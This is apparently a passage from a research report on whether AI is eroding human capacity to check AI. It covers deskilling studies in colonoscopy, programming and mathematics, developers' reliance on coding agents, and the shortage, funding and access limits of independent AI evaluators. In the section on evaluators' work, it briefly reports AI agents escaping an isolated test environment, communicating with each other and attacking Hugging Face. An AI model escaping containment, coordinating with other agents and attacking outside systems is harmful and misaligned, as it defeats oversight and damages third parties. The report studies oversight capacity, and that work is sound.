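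Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the middle column better. AI may not yet save experts enough time, or each expert may be able to pay attention to only so many people. But he relies on studies of junior employment, including the payroll study, and the cause of that study's findings is disputed. Remote work would also push outcomes towards the middle column if it makes each novice take more of an expert's time.

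The model simplifies how people pay for training. Many students borrow to attend law or medical school, although the fees buy teaching rather than years of work beside a leading practitioner. In the basic model, novices also absorb all of their mentor's skill, whatever tasks they do. If real juniors learn mainly by doing routine work themselves, a good mentor won't fully make up for the loss of that work.

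### When an apprentice is worth training

Ide assumes that experts who need labour will hire novices. In Garicano and Rayo's model, training novices stays as worthwhile as before only if a trained person with AI produces at least about 2.72 times as much as AI alone.

Suppose a trained auditor working with AI completes 30 reviews in a period and the AI alone completes 10 of the same quality. The auditor with AI completes 3 times as many as the AI alone, so the firm has as much reason to train auditors as it ever had. A better AI then completes 15 alone, while the auditor using it completes 36. The auditor is more productive than before, but now completes only 2.4 times as many reviews as the AI alone. The firm has less to gain from training a successor and will shorten the apprenticeship. High pay and high output among today's experts therefore don't guarantee that firms will train more of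 them.

The ratio probably varies a lot between kinds of checking. It is 1, far below the threshold, where AI alone does as well as a person with AI. It would be much higher in work such as investigating a company that may be hiding something, if AI can do little of that unaided. So apprenticeships could survive in the hardest kinds of checking and disappear from the easier kinds. But if people normally learn the hard kind by doing the easy kind first, losing the easier apprenticeships would also make it harder to train people for the hard kind.

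The two models can also both be true. A top firm may find apprentices worth training but need only half as many, so the rest would have to learn somewhere else.

### Where the displaced juniors go

Knowing where these young people end up and what they can do ten years later would settle whether fewer people are becoming experts. Employment statistics can easily miss the differences in these outcomes that matter for expertise.

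| What happens to a junior whom a leading firm would once have hired | What employment figures would show | Likely effect on expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a similar job a year or two later | A gap that closes as the group gets older | Small |
| Joins a weaker firm in the same profession | Little or no gap in total employment | Lower skill, if Ide is right about mentors |
| Takes up another occupation | A gap that stays with the group as it ages | Fewer experts |

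Ide notes that current research doesn't yet follow juniors to their next jobs. Anecdotal reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. He also cites studies of earlier hiring shocks, which found that a worse first job had lasting effects on earnings and skill. Those shocks had causes other than AI, but the findings make it less likely that today's juniors will catch up.

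Researchers could trace the moves with the résumé records that Lambert and Schindler used. These include each person's employer, occupation and start date, so they could show whether graduates of the same courses now start at different firms. Earnings would give some idea of how their careers develop, but are a poor measure of how well they check work, since an auditor who misses errors may be paid as well as one who finds them. To measure that skill, researchers would have to give both groups the same work with known errors in it and count how many each person finds without AI.

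That test can't give a ten-year answer until the mid-2030s. The payroll data will give an earlier sign as the young workers get older. Workers who were 22 to 25 in June 2026 will be 26 to 29 in June 2030. If the gap at those ages is still close to 19% then, most of the missing juniors will not have entered the occupations later. If the gap has closed, they will have entered, but there will still be the question of who trained them.

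## Do people who rely on AI lose the ability to check it?

People who already have skilled jobs may also become worse at checking AI. Someone who relies on AI might lose a skill, or never learn it because the AI did the work they would have learned from. Others might have the skill but defer to the AI, accepting a wrong answer they could have caught. Each of these problems needs a different test, as a hypothetical example of a reviewer shows.

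| Effect | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A reviewer who used to catch 80 of 100 errors without AI now catches 50 | Test the same people without AI, before and after a period of using it |
| Never acquiring it | A trainee who learned with AI catches 50, while one who learned without it catches 80 | Train similar beginners with and without AI, then test both groups without it |
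| Deferring | A reviewer catches 80 without AI, but only 50 once an AI has approved the work | Test the same people without AI, and again with an AI that is sometimes wrong |

A reviewer who has lost a skill needs practice, a beginner needs training, and a reviewer who defers to the AI may only need more time or a rule to form their own view first. A test taken only with the AI switched on can't tell these reviewers apart, because all three might score 50.

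### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors performed without AI once they were used to it.

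Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced endoscopists performed these 1,443 procedures. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall was real and AI caused it, doctors working without the tool would miss every adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before.

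*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises several objections from critics. One is that the patients seen before and after the tool arrived differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. In a later Norwegian trial, for example, doctors found a sizeable polyp in 56% of patients who were having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. At those rates, though, about 22 in every 100 patients would have to move from the first group to the second to lower detection by 6 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for some differences between patients, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the tool arrived. Differences they did not measure could explain part of the fall.

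Another objection is that the study did not report withdrawal times. Endoscopists do most of their inspection while withdrawing the camera, so a doctor who withdraws it faster may see less. If the doctors had started to hurry, they would have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

Also, only 19 doctors performed the 1,443 colonoscopies, so the results are weaker evidence about endoscopists in general than if hundreds of doctors had performed them. A few doctors who had a bad three months could account for much of the change. The confidence interval may understate this uncertainty, because it is close to what a simple calculation gives if every colonoscopy counts as independent evidence.

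Two secondary outcomes, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not decline significantly. Critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. I am more cautious about that inference, since advanced growths are less common and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate fall in their detection.

The study was also not randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation or a trend over time could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

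### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no comparable decline in their trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, published in June 2026. They followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

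| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after losing the tool than before getting it.

A change in who performed the colonoscopies can explain why the less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement. The three with the lowest initial detection rates performed 44% of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase and only 12% in the last. If every doctor had kept their original rate, this change would have raised the group's detection rate to about 36%. So there is no sign that the tool taught them anything lasting, or that it harmed them.

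The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill among experienced doctors, because its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they had it, so they may not have relied on it much. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, with no comparison group, so ordinary learning during the trial could have hidden some loss.

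The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe. Doctors' detection without AI held steady after the tool arrived, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Sinonquel called this "a reassuring signal" in *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

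The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the tool was on. A doctor used to waiting for the machine's marks might search less widely on a day without them, then return to old habits within weeks.

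Even a temporary loss of skill could matter for safety, because a tool usually fails while people are using it regularly. A doctor whose tool breaks down would then be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

### What pilots forget

Studies of pilots, who have worked with automation for much longer, help to show which skills are most at risk. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact. But the pilots became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more.

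Manual skill can decline too, however. The study of airline pilots mentioned earlier (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) linked recent flying to better manual performance. This is compatible with Casner's result if manual skills decline slowly and from a high level. The study compared pilots who already differed in how much they flew by hand, so it doesn't prove that automation caused the difference.

Cognitive skills matter more for people who check AI. An evaluator has to notice that something is wrong and work out why, which is more like diagnosing a failed instrument than holding an aircraft steady. If the pattern carries over to evaluators, they could stay fluent with the software and procedures of the job while getting worse at spotting unfamiliar faults, and colleagues who saw only that fluency might not notice the decline.

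### Programmers learning a new tool

There is stronger evidence, from randomised experiments, that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could find errors in code, read it and understand the ideas behind it, skills people need to check AI-written programs.

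The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and didn't finish significantly faster. (The score gap is about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives 17%, and InfoQ (2026) reports averages of 50% and 67%.) The gap was widest on the debugging questions, probably because the people without AI had more practice fixing errors. They typically ran into three during the tasks, while those with AI typically ran into one.

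More than half of the participants had at least seven years of programming experience, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. So the problem affects experienced programmers as well as juniors. An expert is still a beginner with a new tool, and may not learn it properly if AI does the first few tasks.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI by how they used it.

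| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
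| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows, who let the AI do the thinking, averaged about 33%. The twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people without AI, so the whole gap between people with and without AI came from the first twelve. Having the AI write all the code saved only about three and a half minutes compared with working without it.

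This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but it doesn't prove that asking questions protected their learning. The participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Some of the groups were also very small. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using AI.

The experiment also suggests that θ, the earlier measure of how much checking teaches compared with doing, could be close to 1 for people who try to understand the output and much lower for those who don't. Calculating θ exactly would require knowing how people score on the quiz before they have learned anything.

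The study's main limitation is that the tasks took less than an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, whereas professional skill develops over months or years. Participants also received a flat fee and had no reason to learn Trio for their jobs, so they may have delegated more than they would at work. On the other hand, they used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from today's agents, which leave them less to do.

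### Effects after fifteen minutes

Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment on school mathematics, published as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Liu, Christian and colleagues report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) that high school students in that experiment who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

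Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in adults after a much shorter time. In their first experiment, people solved twelve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

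Part of that gap came from a flaw in the experiment. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken without AI. Among the remaining 585 people, the gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

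As in the programming study, the result depended on how people used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The few who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%. They can hardly have benefited from a tool they didn't use, so their score suggests that people who choose different ways of using AI also differ in other ways. However, the groups had done about equally well on the initial test.

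Participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. They had less practice during the session, and some may have got used to quick answers and stopped trying. Their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so they had little reason to persist. These results are therefore better evidence about effort than about lasting skill, and effort might also explain part of the fall among the Polish endoscopists.

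Earlier technology gives some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students can hand a whole problem to a chatbot, including the choice of which calculation to do, which they still have to make themselves when using a calculator. The paper leaves open whether this difference is enough to reverse the usual result.

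### Trusting the agent

Even people with the skill to check AI can fail to do so. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used AI agents at work, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched the agents work. Instead, they mainly reviewed the finished code, using four shortcuts.

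- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The first three can be deference, since an experienced developer is able to read the code but chooses not to. They aren't always mistakes. One developer argued that nobody needs to read the code if people take full responsibility for the tests, which moves the expert's effort to the tests, where it may do more good. But if the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both.

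The fourth shortcut differs because the developer lacks the knowledge to judge the code. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he reviewed every line and "they looked legit". More time would not have helped him much, since he didn't know what a subtle error in Go looks like. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experts rely too much on AI especially when a task is slightly outside their expertise. In such cases, a manager could easily mistake a lack of skill for carelessness.

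Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This agreement may be weak evidence, given the research on correlated errors.

The developers were more careful when a mistake would have worse consequences. Some let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while one read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could fully review. Similar shortcuts might explain the rise in approvals without comment at the company that He and colleagues studied.

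Interviews can show which shortcuts people use, but not how many errors those shortcuts let through. To measure deference, researchers would have to give developers faulty code with and without an agent's assurance that it works, and compare how many faults they find. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks produce more to review, so the temptation to take shortcuts has probably grown.

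### The "verification bottleneck" survey

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) claim that the hard part of solving problems with AI has shifted from finding an answer to verifying it. They surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over six months, during which daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. By the third survey, respondents used AI most for difficult problems but had become less confident that they could prove the answers to such problems correct.

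The evidence for the claim is weak. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and in a group of 23, one person's answer moves a percentage by more than four points. The researchers recruited participants from their own campus, and some people joined or left between surveys. The researchers had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests.

The survey also measured how confident people felt about verifying answers, not how well they could do it. Falling confidence might even be a good sign if people had learned that AI makes mistakes they can't easily see.

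Participants attempted four mathematical problems, and accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest. This drop doesn't show a decline over the six months. The four percentages may not describe the same people, since those for the first three problems correspond to whole numbers out of 21 and the last to a whole number out of 23. Because participants could use ChatGPT, the scores also don't show what they could do without it. Hümmer and colleagues call the study exploratory and say that it can't establish causes.

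### Do the findings apply to AI evaluators?

None of these studies tested people who evaluate AI systems. The findings on learning are probably the most applicable to them, because evaluators often have to learn new tools and understand new kinds of model behaviour, and the programming experiment tested something close to their work. An evaluator who has an AI build every new test may never learn how such tests go wrong.

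It is much less clear whether experienced evaluators would lose skills they already have. An AI tool that flags suspicious passages in a transcript, like one that marks suspected growths on an endoscopist's screen, could lead people to look less carefully at everything else. But an evaluator can stop and reread a transcript, while an endoscopist has to search a moving picture. Evaluators may also have less chance than endoscopists to notice a decline in their skills, since they often don't find out what they missed.

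Evaluators are likely to defer to AI wherever they have more transcripts than they can read, though how much harm this does is unknown. In terms of the coverage ratio, deference makes each check less useful, while losing a skill or never acquiring it reduces the number of experts who can check.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. Records of how people use AI cover millions of users but don't show what those users can do without it.

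A trial of evaluators could measure all three effects. Working evaluators would first read transcripts without AI and mark the faults, such as signs of cheating. Other experts would already have identified these faults independently. Researchers would then randomly assign half the evaluators to do their normal work with an AI assistant for six months and the other half to do it without one. A separate group of beginners would train under the same two conditions.

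Everyone would then take two new tests, one without AI and one with an assistant that wrongly cleared some of the faulty transcripts.

- If the experienced evaluators who used AI got worse at the test without it, compared with those who didn't, they would have lost skill. Testing them again after a month without AI would show whether the loss was temporary.
- If the beginners who trained with AI did worse without it than the other beginners, they would have failed to learn.
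- If people found a fault when working alone but missed similar faults that the assistant had cleared, they would be deferring to it.

The researchers would have to supervise the tests closely. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of participants used AI when the rules forbade it. Employers might refuse to take a useful tool away from half of their evaluators for six months, but they could introduce it to different teams at different times. Researchers could then compare the teams that already had it with those still waiting.

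The number of evaluators matters more than the number of transcripts, as the Polish study showed. Suppose a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of faults caught would be a serious loss, and changes in individual evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that loss, the trial would need about 36 experienced evaluators in each group, or roughly 70 in all, plus the beginners.

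## Are there enough independent evaluators and auditors of AI?

A trial with 70 experienced evaluators would need more people than work at METR, one of the best-known independent evaluators of AI. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026 (CNBC, 2026), and some of them presumably run the organisation rather than test models.

### A small pool that is growing

There is no official count of the people who can evaluate or audit the most advanced AI systems. The available figures cover a few organisations and suggest growth. The table combines CNBC's figures with a March 2024 staff count from TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

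| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| METR's staff | 20 (March 2024) | Fewer than 50 (October 2026) |
| METR's funding | $13.6 million (contributions in 2024) | About $71 million (commitments over six months, announced August 2026) |
| Staff of Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator | 8 (start of 2026) | About 30 (October 2026) |

METR's staff therefore grew by at most about 40% a year. Vals AI grew much faster, but it builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, so its growth may add few people who can audit a developer's safety practices.

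METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers $250,000 to $450,000 a year, with more for exceptional candidates. Even at the top of that range, $71 million would cover the salaries of 50 more researchers for about three years, though METR also has to pay for benefits and computing. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on its hiring.

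Competition from AI developers probably explains part of the difficulty. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies, but developers can also offer shares, which a nonprofit doesn't have. Governments are further behind on pay. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that many of the people who understand AI best work for companies whose pay Congress couldn't match. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, from the usual civil service pay limits for this reason. Public bodies can still grow without hiring the most sought-after researchers. The technology assessment team at the US Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019.

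People also move from developers to evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR in 2022. Such recruits know how a developer works, but they may also hold shares in it, which they often can't sell for some time, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they assessed. A waiting period would reduce that conflict of interest, but it would make the evaluator's job less attractive to anyone who hopes to work for a developer later.

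A developer could also remove a whole team from the independent pool by buying it. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI reportedly considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

A proper count would include Apollo Research and Transluce, two other nonprofit or specialist evaluators, as well as the accounting firms entering the field and the government teams in Britain, the United States and the European Union. It would also separate people who can lead an assessment from lawyers, managers and policy staff. Figures on new entrants need to distinguish those who join independent evaluators from those who join developers. A fellowship that trains 100 people a year adds little to the independent pool if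 90 of them join developers. A statistic on how many new AI PhDs go into "industry" would put the evaluator Vals AI in the same category as OpenAI.

### Demand is growing faster

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further by promising to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for weeks or months.

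Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI.

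Six people is a small team for a company with thousands of employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will leave some unreviewed. Krell compares them with bank examiners, who work at large banks in bigger, rotating teams and follow procedures that regulators have developed over decades.

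Even teams this small would soon use up the available evaluators. If METR placed six people at each of the six companies that signed the accord, it would need 36 people, or at least 73% of its full-time staff. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners also call for each company to have several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks. Three teams of six at each of the six companies would require 108 people.

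New laws will add to the demand for AI evaluators and auditors. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

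These two California laws mainly govern who may do the checking. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require more checks, and he released their recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts want the state to set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. If it does, evaluators would have to examine many versions of each model, not just the one a company is about to release.

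Faster AI development gives evaluators more work even without new laws. METR studied Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate is uncertain, and METR's researchers disagreed about parts of it. If, for example, the number of checks needed doubled in a year while the number of evaluators grew by 40% and each did as many checks as before, the share of needed checks that get done would fall by 30%.

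So the pool of independent evaluators doesn't seem to be shrinking. It is probably growing more slowly than the work.

### What evaluators spend their time on

Some of the most basic measurements of AI need a lot of skilled labour. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR has to know how long each task takes a person. The most reliable way to find out is to time qualified people doing the task. When METR updated its tests in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest.

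Timing three people on each of those 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours, or about 16 weeks of full-time work for one person. An organisation of METR's size could manage that. But each task needs people with the right speciality who are free for a day or more, and some will fail to finish. The hours needed also rise as models improve, because only longer tasks can then distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

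Tests that measure how long a task takes someone without AI also require people who still work that way. Deskilling could therefore make these tests less accurate even if no evaluator lost any skill. A programmer who has relied on an AI assistant for three years may take longer without it than an equally experienced programmer did in 2023, which would make the task look harder and the model that completes it look more capable.

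Evaluators also investigate accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

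METR reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three investigators had spent eight hours a day reading them for all six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand."

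This case is a useful test of the claim that AI tools let fewer experts check more. Three investigators could not have covered the material without the tools, but they had to judge work they didn't fully trust, with little time to check it. Either more investigators or more days would have helped, so it is hard to say whether the shortage was of experts or of access to the company.

### Shortages of money and access

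Many people who work on AI evaluation would say the main problems are how companies treat evaluators and how evaluators can earn a living. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money is part of the problem because evaluation needs a viable business model. An evaluator who publishes an unfavourable report may lose future work.

METR's difficulty in hiring shows that money isn't always enough, but METR may be unusual. It attracts large donations, which a new evaluator without its reputation might not. Donations may also be less dependable than fees or public funding, and people may hesitate to train for a profession whose income could disappear in a few years.

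There is stronger evidence that evaluators lack the access they need. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every serious method of attack they had verified. The Institute had the expertise to check this claim, so hiring more experts would have made little difference.

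Timing can restrict access too. Companies used to let outsiders test a model shortly before its release, after the main decisions about its training had been made. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo provides this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't affect the point about timing.

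Embedding evaluators is meant to solve these problems. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The arrangements OpenAI announced in November offer less access than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one in detail.

- Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts.
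- They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- OpenAI provides computing and office space but pays no fee.

Transluce states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. However, the organization can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so readers can see which questions the evaluators couldn't answer. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the unredacted findings.

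Critics also object to limits on assessors' access to OpenAI's staff and internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet. The company said it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

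In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as mishandling sensitive company information. Two of them, both safety researchers, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who have heard about the firings may now tell evaluators less.

Developers have legitimate reasons for some limits. A report might reveal a security weakness or a valuable training method, and Anthropic keeps the right to require certain redactions. But if the company alone decides what is too sensitive, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being careful or hiding something. In METR's study of Anthropic's pace, redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates.

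Poor access lowers the coverage ratio because each expert can do fewer useful checks. Ten evaluators who can't see the relevant records may accomplish less than two who can.

A fourth explanation is that the methods are weak. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make test results informative about situations beyond the test. If they are right, more evaluators with money and full access would still produce unreliable results for a while, though some could work on better methods.

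### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Extra funding might not solve the problem that evaluators depend on AI companies for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wonders what they leave out of their reports.

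Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI evaluation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on the company it examines. Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in the long term, but for now it pays Accenture directly.

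Pooled funding would remove only evaluators' financial dependence on AI companies. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, yet its researcher Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The pressure comes from needing the company's permission to do the work, which a legal right of access would address but a larger budget would not.

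Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license independent verification organisations. The government would set the safety outcomes a developer must achieve, and competing verifiers would work out how to test for them. A developer that chose to take part would gain some protection from legal liability. A verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Freedman thinks government oversight would stop verifiers from approving everything to keep their clients. He also thinks a separate technical body could protect factual findings from political arguments over what to do about them.

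In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl rejects the plan. Scholl points out that the American government also certified the credit-rating agencies. Banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to another agency if one refused the top rating. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and were too small to threaten the agencies' survival. Scholl expects licensed AI verifiers to compete on speed and cost in the same way, and to test only for the minimum the government requires.

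The choice of verifier matters because a developer can approach one after another until one approves its model. A dangerous model could therefore be approved even if each verifier independently had an 80% chance of rejecting it.

| Verifiers the developer can approach | Chance that at least one approves the dangerous model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Training more verifiers would make this worse, because the developer would have more of them to try. If the state assigned one verifier at random and its decision were final, the chance would stay at 20% however many there were. The example exaggerates the effect if verifiers use similar methods and tend to make the same mistakes, or if they have to disclose earlier rejections. But it shows that a larger pool doesn't necessarily make checks stronger.

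California's experts recommend that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors itself. Assignment would answer Scholl's main complaint, but he objects that random assignment removes the competition Freedman is counting on to improve testing, because a verifier with better methods would win no extra work. The state could perhaps reward good methods, for example by giving more assignments to verifiers that find more planted faults.

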